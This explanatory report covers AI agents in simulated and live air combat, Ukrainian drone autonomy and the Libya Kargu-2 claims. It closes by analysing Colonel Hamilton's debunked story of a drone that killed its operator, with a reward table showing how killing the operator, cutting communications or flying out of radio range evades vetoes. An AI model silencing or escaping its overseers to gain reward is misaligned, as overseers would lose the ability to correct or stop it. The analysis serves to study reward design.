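Heron's agent won mainly with accurate gun attacks from in front of its opponent, often on the first pass. Georgia Tech's research institute (GTRI), which also entered a team, calls this a difficult manoeuvre that fighter pilots do not typically use. Two aircraft flying straight at each other can also easily collide. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agent in the simulator had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe.

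Lockheed's rewards show how an agent can learn to fight like this. Pope and colleagues write that the shooter policies learned to attack from every side, including head-on, because their aiming reward ignored the opponent's direction. The simulator's score also counted only damage, so it did not penalize flying dangerously close. A head-on pass exposes both aircraft equally, and the one that aims faster and more accurately does more damage. If two jets approach each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour, each has the other in gun range for only 1.4 seconds. In that time, an agent that issues 50 commands a second can correct its aim about 70 times, while a human pilot with a reaction delay of about 0.2 seconds can make only a few corrections.

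Heron's opponent, call sign Banger, had graduated from the US Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors. DeMay and colleagues report that he survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, when he used sharp manoeuvres out of the plane of the turn to prolong it. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the course 5–0, so luck is unlikely to explain the results.

A dogfight, like a chase between drones, is a better test of outmanoeuvring an opponent than a race is. Pope and colleagues report that their agent sometimes outmanoeuvred its opponents by exploiting mistakes that gave up a good position. But Heron's quick wins seem to have depended more on precise aim than on anticipating what Banger would do.

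### Objections to the trials

The simulator gave the agents the other aircraft's position, speed, orientation and remaining health without sensor noise. Motion capture gave some racing drones a similar advantage. In *Welcome to the future of air combat*, Hunt argues that no real aircraft could see so precisely in every direction, and quotes the pilots' saying "lose sight, lose the fight".

APL had tried to reduce this imbalance. Banger's virtual-reality headset showed him an enlarged image of the enemy aircraft and information intended to match the agent's, including the opponent's distance and relative altitude. But he had to read and interpret a display, while the agent received the same information directly as numbers. DeMay and colleagues themselves call the perfect information unrealistic.

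The fights were also much simpler than real air combat. Each involved two aircraft armed only with guns, without radar or wingmen. Hunt considers this reasonable for a first experiment, since too many variables would have made the result hard to interpret, but he is concerned about what people conclude from it. The agent took every chance to shoot and, in his view, considered only the next 5 to 10 seconds. Banger tried to control the fight and mostly avoided low-probability shots that would have made him lose speed or height. Hunt argues that the agent's approach would almost certainly lose in a fight with several aircraft and missiles.

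The aircraft was simulated too. Pope and colleagues say experts generally consider the flight model very accurate. But the simulations lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane", according to Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager at DARPA, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. An agent could therefore win with a turn that would overload a real jet.

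Finally, GTRI points out that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality, and suggests that Banger might have done better in a real aircraft. APL had refined the display with current and former pilots, but good design doesn't replace practice. The headset also couldn't reproduce the forces of a hard turn, which deprived Banger of a cue that pilots use but spared him the physical strain.

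The organisers had asked whether an algorithm could learn close combat at all, and whether companies outside the defence industry could contribute. DeMay and colleagues answer yes to both questions, and add that the aim is to put such software alongside pilots, not to replace them. The organisers never claimed that the trials had settled whether software fights better than pilots. Tim Grayson, who directed the responsible DARPA office, said in a statement published by DARPA (2020) that the next steps were to test the algorithms on real aircraft and measure how far pilots trusted them.

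### The X-62A flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme had planned to test the agents on small drones first, but it went straight to a full-sized jet, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that agents from four developers flew it in early December 2022 over Edwards Air Force Base in California. Their opponents and weapons were simulated. Hefron said the team had no major problems but found differences from the simulator.

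In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to attacks, and finally flew the two jets nose to nose. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, says they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably their combined speed, in which case they were just over a second from meeting. The distance was within AlphaDogfight's gun range but four times its lower limit.

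Kohler counts 21 test flights in total, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 21 were flown before the dogfights began. The public learned of the dogfights in April 2024, seven months after they took place.

#### Changing the software

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme. According to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), engineers could load a new version while the jet waited to take off, and the crew could switch between versions of an agent during flight. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, called this a fundamental change in how the aviation industry develops software.

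The number of lines changed is a poor measure of how much the aircraft's behaviour changed, because a learned policy is stored in its network's numerical settings. Retraining can change how an agent flies in many situations without altering a line of code, so successful flights with one version are weaker evidence about the next. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours, and credited the X-62A's safety trip system, which can disconnect the agent.

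#### What the safety pilots did

Two pilots sat in the X-62A during the dogfights, and either the agent or a pilot could fly it. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the switch for disengaging the agent during the dogfights. Hefron said they had not had to take control in the flights leading up to the dogfights either.

This is encouraging, but 21 flights is a small number. An agent that needed rescuing on one flight in ten would still complete 21 in a row without rescue about 11% of the time. The team also tested several agents and many versions, so no single version flew close to 21 times. The Air Force still wanted pilots on board who could take over within seconds, which is important evidence about the state of the technology.

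#### Holding the agents to training rules

Fighter pilots follow detailed rules to prevent accidents when they practise combat. Valpiani said that F-16 and F/A-18 pilots had still had dozens of mid-air collisions over the last few decades. He defined trust in an agent by whether it achieved the aim of the exercise while complying with these "well-codified norms". He also said the agents sometimes behaved in ways the team had not expected.

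The team trained and tested the agents to meet safety and ethical requirements, according to a Pentagon update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The safety requirements were to stay within the aircraft's flight limits and avoid hitting the ground or other aircraft. The requirements the Pentagon calls ethical were to follow combat training rules and keep to permitted weapon zones and clear lines of fire. Before the live flights, the team added the structural limits missing from the earlier simulations.

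The Pentagon says this testing came "in advance of formal verification methods", which would prove mathematically that an agent cannot break a rule. The team could therefore show only that the agents complied in the situations it tested. Kohler describes the flights as proof that such software can operate safely, but gives no figures for how often agents broke a rule in simulation or in flight.

#### The missing result

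Officials have not published the number of wins and losses, which Defense One reports they withheld for "national security reasons". Hefron told reporters that asking who had won did not capture the purpose of the tests. SlashGear's *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight* claims that the Air Force rated the agent about even with the human pilot, but no official statement confirms this.

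In December 2023, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said that "the AI wins routinely" in DARPA's work on crewed and uncrewed fighters, but he did not specify whether he meant real flights. He may have meant simulations, since Hefron said that agents consistently beat human pilots there.

Kendall explained the advantage by saying that a pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act and software takes a microsecond, which greatly overstates the difference. Lockheed's agent sent a command every 20 milliseconds, or 20,000 microseconds, and a real jet then needs more time to respond. Kendall also argued that a human in the loop, who must approve each action, would lose the fight, and so would a supervisor who tried to intervene. If he is right, the safety pilots could protect the X-62A from an accident, but their interventions would make it less effective in combat.

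#### Where the agents got their information

The secrecy about the score matters less than it might seem, because even a clear win would not have answered the main objection to AlphaDogfight. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a test pilot's paper, notes that the X-62A tests did not include real-world sensors or non-cooperative adversaries. The agents must have received the other jet's position some other way, most likely through a data link with that jet. An enemy aircraft would not transmit its position and might try to hide it.

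### Measuring pilots' trust

Valpiani defines trust by how the agent behaves, but DARPA also wanted to know what pilots do when they rely on the agent. DARPA's plan is for the agent to fly the dogfight while the pilot on board manages the wider battle. A pilot who doesn't trust the agent will keep checking it and have less attention for everything else.

According to DARPA's release, test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses for clues about whether they trusted the software. In January 2023, the Test Pilot School held a simulator event to gauge how closely the pilots and the agent were aligned. DARPA planned further flights in the X-62A that year to calibrate trust, or match it to what the agent can do, but the release contains no results from any of these tests.

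A pilot may be calm simply because they are unaware of a danger, so physiological measurements are useful only alongside separate evidence of how often the agent makes mistakes. If training made pilots relax with an agent that had not improved, their measured trust would rise while the risk stayed the same. Too little trust is also a practical problem. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, believed pilots would resist uncrewed wingmen unless the Air Force first convinced them that the aircraft were safe to fly with.

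### From close combat to long range

The combat demonstrations with the X-62A continued in 2024, according to DARPA's programme page, *ACE*. Since then, the best-documented flights have moved to combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft find each other with sensors and fight with missiles.

#### Centaur on the Gripen E

In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German defence company Helsing flew an agent called Centaur on a Gripen E over the Baltic Sea. Helsing (2025) reports training it by reinforcement learning and self-play. The pilot switched Centaur on and could take back control at any time. While active, Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and gave the pilot commands to fire. Breaking Defense describes these commands as cues, so the software judged when a shot was worthwhile and the pilot took it.

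On the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur faced a real Gripen D. According to Saab (2025), Centaur used sensor data to track its opponent, while the team varied the starting distances and speeds and switched off the data from the command system to see whether Centaur could manage without it. This was a more realistic test of sensing than the X-62A flights. Helsing claims "human-level capabilities" for Centaur, but its release gives no results from the encounters with the Gripen D.

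The pilot's control over the weapons is also a limited check on Centaur's judgment. Beyond visual range, the pilot cannot look out of the cockpit to confirm a target. If bad sensor data has misled Centaur, the pilot's display may well be based on the same data. Requiring the pilot to approve a shot then protects better against errors in Centaur's tactics than against errors in its information.

In November 2026 Saab announced that it had also flown its own AI agent. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that the agent controlled a Gripen E in long-range combat scenarios after training in simulators. Saab says the agent could support a pilot in the cockpit or fly an uncrewed aircraft alongside one. Shephard Media's *Saab's flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that the company expects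 the technology could enter operational testing or use within months.

Peter Nilsson, who heads the Saab programme, was more cautious about how ready it is. In Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen*, he says that turning the successful flights into a reliable capability that keeps improving is a harder problem. He also says that one hour of a simulated exercise can generate as much data as a billion hours of human flying. That much data could help an agent practise rare situations, but if the simulator modelled a sensor or an opponent badly, all of it would contain the same errors.

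#### Ordinary F-16s

In July 2026 the US defence research agency DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown an F-16, one of a group of standard jets modified under a programme called VENOM. Engineers connected the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot on board monitors the agent and can use a switch to change between human and software control, an arrangement known as a human on the loop.

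Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, a successor to the dogfighting programme, will use these jets for long-range combat involving several aircraft. DARPA says hard questions remain about whether such agents can perform well and deserve trust in a confusing battle. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* describes the programme's plan to give agents incomplete and uncertain information, which AlphaDogfight and the X-62A flights did not do.

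#### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force plans to apply the lessons of these tests to its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. Kendall said the success of the dogfighting programme contributed to his decision to go ahead with them. In 2024 the Air Force expected to field more than a thousand over the next decade. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) describes the first two designs, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which were due to fly in mid-2025.

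Under DARPA's plan, which Moscioni quotes, a person may set the overall strategy, choose the targets and decide which weapon to use, while the software handles the details of manoeuvring and engagement tactics. Anduril's software is meant to let one operator direct many aircraft. In an essay for Aerospace America, Lee, Breau and Erhardt expect pilots to adjust how much independence their uncrewed wingmen have. They say an aircraft on passive surveillance might need only a person monitoring it, while one carrying missiles will need a person to approve each weapon release.

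| Aircraft | What the software decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated F-16, 2020 | All manoeuvres and aiming | The opponent and the rules, in advance |
| X-62A, 2022–2023 | Manoeuvres in the practice fight | The exercise, and whether to disengage the agent |
| Gripen E with Centaur, 2025 | Manoeuvres and when to recommend a shot | When to switch it on, firing, and whether to take back control |
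| VENOM F-16, 2026 | Control of the flight | The test, and whether to take back control |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft, as planned | Manoeuvres and engagement tactics | Strategy, targets, weapons and approval to fire |

The planned aircraft will have no pilot on board to take over from the software. A human wingman could still send orders by radio, but Lee and colleagues warn that even a short break in the link could ruin a mission that depended on remote piloting. They conclude that some decisions have to be made on board. The plan therefore depends on keeping the choice of target separate from the manoeuvres that follow it. But an agent that controls the manoeuvres also influences which targets come within reach, and it may leave the person only a few seconds to approve a shot.

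### Whether dogfighting is a useful test

Some doubts about these programmes concern dogfighting itself. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) notes that better sensors and weapons have gradually made long-range combat the main kind. Hunt calls the AlphaDogfight contest "classic — or anachronistic", and thinks an operational AI fighter is unlikely to fly a close dogfight before 2040. On this view, DARPA chose a problem that suits software well but seldom arises in war.

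Air combat may also not need reinforcement learning. Researchers have worked on algorithms for it since the 1950s, and Pope and colleagues cite an agent that had already beaten a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school in a simulator. The agent used genetic fuzzy trees, a method that adjusts sets of approximate if-then rules by repeated selection. Simple programmed behaviour is also easier to predict and check. Lee and colleagues point out that drones already use it to take off, land and hold their position, and that the Air Force intends to build on these functions before giving software more freedom.

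AlphaDogfight offers some evidence against relying on simple rules for close combat. APL rated its scripted opponent as equivalent to a novice pilot and its self-taught one as equivalent to an expert. However, APL built both for practice, and a larger effort might have produced a much better scripted opponent. A rule-based agent might also be good enough for a wingman that rarely has to dogfight.

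Supporters of the programme mostly accept that dogfights are rare. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that focusing on the X-62A's ability to dogfight "misses the point", because the team used dogfighting to test learned software in the air. Pope and colleagues add that human pilots have to master dogfighting manoeuvres before they move on to more complicated missions. A dogfight is fast and dangerous, and its training rules are explicit enough for engineers to detect when an agent breaks one. The VENOM modification, which now supports research on long-range combat, also came out of the dogfighting programme.

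These are good reasons to use dogfighting to test whether an agent can fly safely near another aircraft. Dogfighting is a much weaker test of the judgments a pilot would have to trust an agent to make at long range, such as whether a radar contact is hostile. In AlphaDogfight and the X-62A flights, people had decided who the opponent was before the fight began.

Dogfighting against a cooperative opponent also doesn't test resistance to deception. Hunt warns that an enemy could work out how an agent perceives its surroundings and change tactics to exploit it, as the attackers of the Go program KataGo did. The habit of taking every available shot, which won AlphaDogfight, might also be a weakness. A pilot who knows an agent does this could offer it a poor shot to draw it out of position, or towards a second aircraft it has not detected.

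## Autonomous drones in the war in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both armies fly drones against enemies who jam radio signals, hide their vehicles and put out decoys, whereas the dogfighting agents flew against opponents who didn't try to deceive their sensors. Most of the software on the drones in Ukraine does much less than the agent in the F-16. A person usually finds and selects the target, and the software steers the drone over the last stretch. This software spread because pilots often lose contact with their drones just before impact.

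### Why jamming led to autonomy

A pilot flies an FPV drone by radio, sending commands and receiving video. A jammer can drown out either signal with noise on the same frequency. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) uses interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and companies to trace the resulting contest between drones and jammers. In 2022 Russian forces mounted their jammers on trucks weighing several tonnes. During 2023 both sides shrank jammers to between 1 and 30 kg, small enough for individual soldiers and vehicles.

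Drones also lose their signal without jamming, for example when they drop behind a hill. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described another cause to Business Insider, as relayed in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. The Hornet, a longer-range attack drone, communicates with its operator through a satellite terminal. A steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellites, so contact tends to fail during the attack, when the pilot most needs it.

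Some drones are immune to jamming because their commands and video travel through a thin optical fibre that trails behind them. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Russia began producing these drones in large numbers in late 2024. Their range is usually 10 to 25 km, and the fibre makes them heavier, slower and harder to control. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that this simple solution had worked far better than AI targeting.

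The alternative is to let software finish the attack. Software can also replace satellite navigation, which both sides jam. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) cites the Ukrainian defence ministry's description of drones that compare roads and rivers in the camera image with stored satellite pictures. Racing drones similarly correct their position using a map of the gates, but a landscape changes with the seasons and shelling.

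### How terminal guidance works and how it fails

In the usual form of terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone until the target appears in the video, then marks it on the screen. The software looks for the same object in each new image and steers towards it, even if the link to the pilot breaks. Kostiuk and colleagues compare it to an autopilot that takes over for the last few hundred metres.

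The simplest systems follow a patch of the image that contrasts with its background, without identifying it. More advanced ones use a neural network trained to recognise types of object, which helps them keep tracking a target in a cluttered scene.

Both can lose the target when smoke or trees cover it, or switch to the wrong object, such as a similar vehicle passing nearby. A network that recognises a type of tank may not distinguish Russian tanks from Ukrainian ones, because both armies use many of the same Soviet designs. If the pilot mistakes a decoy for a real vehicle and selects it, the drone is wasted even if the guidance works perfectly.

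A soldier whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly on uneven ground. Other pilots value it. *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a Gaze article relaying a Reuters report, cites a pilot with the call sign Mex, who described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 km away and said the drone would never have reached it without the extra guidance.

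Terminal guidance also makes it harder to call off an attack. A drone that locks on 500 metres from its target and flies at 90 km/h takes 20 seconds to get there, and a civilian car could pull up beside the target in that time. A pilot with a working link could turn the drone away. But terminal guidance is useful because it can finish the attack after the link is lost, when the pilot can no longer intervene.

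### How widely Ukraine uses it

Short-range FPV drones were the first to get AI guidance on a large scale, in 2025, and longer-range winged drones followed in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. Most of the figures come from the Ukrainian government. In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use for strikes (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI*). Over 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, according to ministry figures in LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). These figures count products and companies, so they don't show how often soldiers use the software.

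The ministry also claims that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026. It gives no starting figure, so the rise could be from 50 a month to 500, or from 5,000 to 50,000. Either is possible, since Ukraine produced 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. No independent source appears to have checked the tenfold increase.

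An unnamed defence source told Janes (2026), a publisher of defence information, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones against targets inside Russia in three months, or roughly 110 a day. The source also said that most of these strikes used AI guidance. Both claims come from one person and cover only one type of drone.

### Hit rates with and without guidance

There is much less evidence on whether the guidance hits targets more often than a pilot does. Kostiuk and colleagues write that even modest aiming software raised hit rates against moving vehicles and dug-in positions, but they give no figures.

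The ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, announced the most informative test in September 2026. Seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

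This shows that several makers can hit a moving vehicle, which the soldier quoted by Euromaidan Press had found difficult. It gives little evidence of how reliably they do so, because a system that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time. If all seven systems hit on 60% of attempts, at least six would pass about 16% of the time. The ministry reports no results for human pilots on the same task and doesn't mention jamming or decoys in its description of the test. It also had an interest in the outcome, since it wants to spread the technology as widely as possible.

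Even accurately reported hit rates can be hard to compare. If a unit launches 100 guided drones, 40 get close enough to lock onto a target, and 32 hit, the hit rate is 80% per lock but only 32% per launch. A maker could truthfully advertise the first number even though a commander cares about the second. Units may also give guided drones to their best crews or save them for places with heavy jamming, and either choice would distort a comparison with ordinary drones. A fair test would randomly assign guided and ordinary drones to similar missions and count every launch.

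### Who selects the target

The ministry maintains that a human still decides whether to strike, which fits the evidence on most systems. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that these systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. Kostiuk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion almost a year later.

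The Hornet is harder to classify. Zhluktenko cites it as a drone with a target lock, which continues to a target the operator has already chosen. But Nick Brown of Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them". Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, relays his account and adds that recent attacks have hit supply vehicles. Supply lorries can look much like civilian ones, so they are harder to identify than tanks.

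Both accounts may be correct. The software might propose a target for the operator to confirm while the link works, and carry on alone when it doesn't. How often it carries on alone is not public. The frequency matters because a person who "makes the decision" may have approved a particular lorry seconds before impact, or only an area before launch. At 200 km/h, a drone needs about 48 minutes to fly 100 miles, and the traffic on a road will have changed by then.

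One expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to the target area, where it then searches by itself. He expects operators to remain necessary for years. He warns that if a drone had to fly 200 km on its own, an error on the way could make it a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

### The Libya report of 2021

A much-quoted case from before the full-scale war in Ukraine is similarly uncertain. In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the UN arms embargo, suggested in one paragraph of a 548-page report that a drone might have attacked people without an operator's command.

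In 2020, the Tripoli government's forces, with Turkish support, pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel writes that uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons hunted down these troops and their supply convoys. It names the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target, as an example of the autonomous weapons. It adds that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operator.

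This wording establishes less than many readers assumed, because the "or" means the attacks could all have come from remotely piloted aircraft. The panel also writes that the weapons "remotely engaged" the troops, which fits a human operator at least as well as an autonomous drone. The statement about programming describes what the weapons could do, and the panel's paragraph gives no date, place or victim for any autonomous attack. An operator can also fly the Kargu-2 manually, according to the American broadcaster KPBS (2021).

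The report also does not establish that an autonomous drone killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out. A casebook from the International Committee of the Red Cross reprints an article from The Verge that attributes "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces to the drone attacks. In the panel's text, however, the phrase refers to the Pantsir S-1, an air defence system those forces used. The losses were missile launchers, although their crews may also have died.

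The manufacturer, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously, as reported in Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM had an obvious interest in denying it, but nobody has published evidence that would show whether the drone could do so. The United Nations declined to comment, according to a New York Times article in the AI Incident Database.

The panel concluded that Turkey had supplied the Kargu-2 to Libya in breach of the embargo, which was the question it had to answer. One of the drones may well have attacked without a command, but the report does not show that it did. Investigators can identify a drone from its wreckage, but not who or what selected its target. For that, they would need the drone's records or a reliable account from its operators, and the same is true of a Hornet strike today.

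### Interceptor drones

Ukraine also uses drones to shoot down other drones, especially the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. According to a New York Times report reposted by JL (2026), the Ukrainian military began deploying human-piloted interceptors in August 2025, and since November interceptors had also made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones.

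In June 2026, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a more automated system. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Autonomous Technology to Hunt Down Shahed Drones*, the Ukrainian company MaXon Systems developed it, and a special forces unit tested it in combat in the Kharkiv region. The operator watches the targets' movements, selects one and orders the attack. Kyiv Post reports that, according to Fedorov, the interceptor then does the rest by itself.

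Officials say that software carries out 95% of the interception process, from launch to impact. The figure is not a hit rate, nor does it mean that software makes 95% of the important decisions, since the operator still chooses the target. The evidence so far comes from the minister, the maker and a video published by Brave1, and none of these sources includes a success rate.

Reported totals for interceptors of all kinds are much larger. UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* cites Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, as saying they destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones start autonomous Russian Shahed interceptions* (2026) cites Reuters for a total of only about 1,500 so far. The Reuters count may be older or may exclude smaller drones. If Syrskyi's figure is roughly right, the "dozens" of AI-assisted hits over several months were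 a tiny share of all interceptions, and human pilots still carried out nearly all of them.

That share will probably grow. In April 2026 the ministry said the military had already received twice as many interceptors that year as in all of 2025, according to LB.ua's *Міноборони протестувало нове покоління FPV-дронів* (2026). Training a good pilot takes time, and software that steers the interceptor would let less experienced people use it. A Shahed is also a better target for software than a vehicle is. It stands out against the sky and carries nobody, so a mistake is less likely to kill a bystander, although an interceptor that locked onto a friendly aircraft could do serious harm.

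Intercepting a Shahed resembles the pursuit experiments at KTH but is usually easier. Most Shaheds fly a programmed route to a fixed target, with no pilot on board to watch for a pursuer. An interceptor has to be fast and accurate to hit one, but it rarely has to predict a deliberate evasive turn.

### Groups of drones

Ukrainian units have also sent drones into combat in coordinated groups. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, these groups usually consist of three to eight drones attacking one local objective. People often call them swarms, although the word suggests hundreds of aircraft making decisions together.

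One example is the software of a Ukrainian company, Swarmer. A person sets the objective, and the software assigns tasks to the individual drones, including each one's route and arrival time. Swarmer trained the software to imitate experienced pilots, using data from more than 82,000 combat missions by the company's count. The size of the training set doesn't show that drones coordinated by the software hit more targets than the same number flown separately.

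Jamming is again the main difficulty. A single drone with terminal guidance can work without a radio link, but drones that coordinate during flight have to exchange messages. More drones also mean more network traffic and a higher cost. Frontline soldiers interviewed by Kostiuk and colleagues remain cautious. The researchers call the capability "emerging and experimental" and think it mainly reduces the operator's workload.

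### Do race victories foretell combat drones?

In the Small Wars Journal in February 2026, Bunker and Bunker argued that the MonoRace victories over three champions had crossed a "former firebreak", with consequences for battlefields around the world. DroneXL, a trade blog, makes a stronger version of the argument. Because racing drones and military FPV drones have much in common, and most of the military ones still need pilots, who get tired, it expects strike drones that need no radio link, swarms that coordinate in flight, and software that adapts to jamming. It acknowledges that a human beat the AI in January 2026, but regards this as a temporary setback like those Go and chess programs had.

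This is partly right, because a weapon that has lost its satellite signal and contact with its pilot would benefit from MonoRace's ability to fly with one camera and cheap hardware.

The race course was a very unusual environment, and the drone depended on the features that made it unusual. DroneXL is therefore wrong to describe the environment as "unpredictable" and free of artificial constraints.

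| | Race in Abu Dhabi | Attack at the front |
|---|---|---|
| What the drone looks for | Square gates of a known size | Vehicles, people or aircraft of many kinds |
| Where it is | Marked on a map in advance | Often unknown, and it may move |
| What the other side does | Flies the same course | Jams, hides, shoots and sets out decoys |
| What a mistake costs | The heat | A missed target, or the wrong people's lives |

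MonoRace used its map to reject false gates, but an attacking drone has no map that shows where a hidden vehicle is. Race gates also stay in view and are not disguised. Finding and identifying the target is most of the work in a real attack, and the Abu Dhabi race did not test it.

Both armies adopted fibre-optic drones in large numbers because they keep their connection, even though they fly worse than ordinary FPV drones. This is further evidence against the argument, because soldiers would not have accepted worse flight if agility decided most attacks. Flying slightly faster makes little difference against a stationary target such as a parked lorry.

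Autonomous weapons would probably have spread at much the same rate if MonoRace had lost the first Abu Dhabi championship in 2025. Ukrainian companies were already adding guidance to FPV drones on a large scale that year, in response to jamming. Kostiuk and colleagues write that fast, inexpensive computer vision currently suits the final strike better than more complex AI.

Racing methods could matter more when the target flies fast and tries to escape. An interceptor chasing a piloted drone would benefit from a policy that controls the motors directly and from training against evasive opponents. To use either, it would first have to find the drone with its own sensors instead of motion capture.

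Nobody appears to have published evidence that a fielded drone has outmanoeuvred a skilled human. The ministry's test used a moving vehicle, but its announcement does not mention a driver who tried to avoid the drone. Shahed interceptions mostly involve targets without pilots. Drones with terminal guidance have no doubt hit vehicles whose drivers swerved, but following a vehicle through a swerve takes only a quick correction. To show that drones can do more, someone would have to record many encounters with pilots who could see the drone coming and were free to evade it, then compare the results with those of human-flown interceptors. The Ukrainian military may have such recordings, but it has good reasons to keep them secret while the war continues.

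## The story of the drone that attacked its operator

None of the drones described so far outwitted its supervisors. The best-known story of a drone doing so comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force. In May 2023, he described a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator vetoed its targets. Within about ten days he said the Air Force had never run such a simulation, but he still called the outcome plausible. Whether it is plausible depends on how designers reward a drone and whether its software has any information about the operator.

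### What Hamilton said

Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. The Society published an account of his talk in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, by Robinson and Bridgewater. In Hamilton's story, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

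Hamilton described this as something that had happened, using phrases such as "we were training it in simulation". On 1 June, DroneXL (2023) reported it as a recent US military simulation, and the story spread widely on social media.

A day later, on 2 June, the Society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and called the story a thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quotes Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek as saying the service had not conducted any such simulations. Hamilton said the same, but added that the Air Force would not "need to in order to realize that this is a plausible outcome".

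Full Fact could not trace the thought experiment's origin or independently check which simulations the Air Force had run. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* points out that the press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Hamilton worked. That is a reasonable doubt about Stefanek's denial, but Hamilton, who was responsible for AI testing, also denied that the test happened. His original account gives no date, simulator or training method. Nobody appears to have produced any record of the test since, so it very probably never took place.

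### How a reward can favour silencing the operator

An example shows why Hamilton considered the outcome plausible. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys. There are ten sites, the operator vetoes four, and the drone may fire whenever no veto reaches it. The designers then add a 50-point penalty for killing the operator.

| What the drone does | Points without the penalty | Points with the penalty |
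|---|---|---|
| Obeys every veto | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator first | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the communication tower first | 100 | 100 |
| Flies behind a hill, out of radio contact | 100 | 100 |

The penalty makes killing the operator worse than obeying, but other ways of silencing the operator still earn 100 points. The designers could penalise those too, but they would have to think of every one. The penalty must also be larger than the gain from silencing the operator. That gain is 40 points here, so a penalty of 50 is enough, but with a hundred sites and forty vetoes the gain would be 400.

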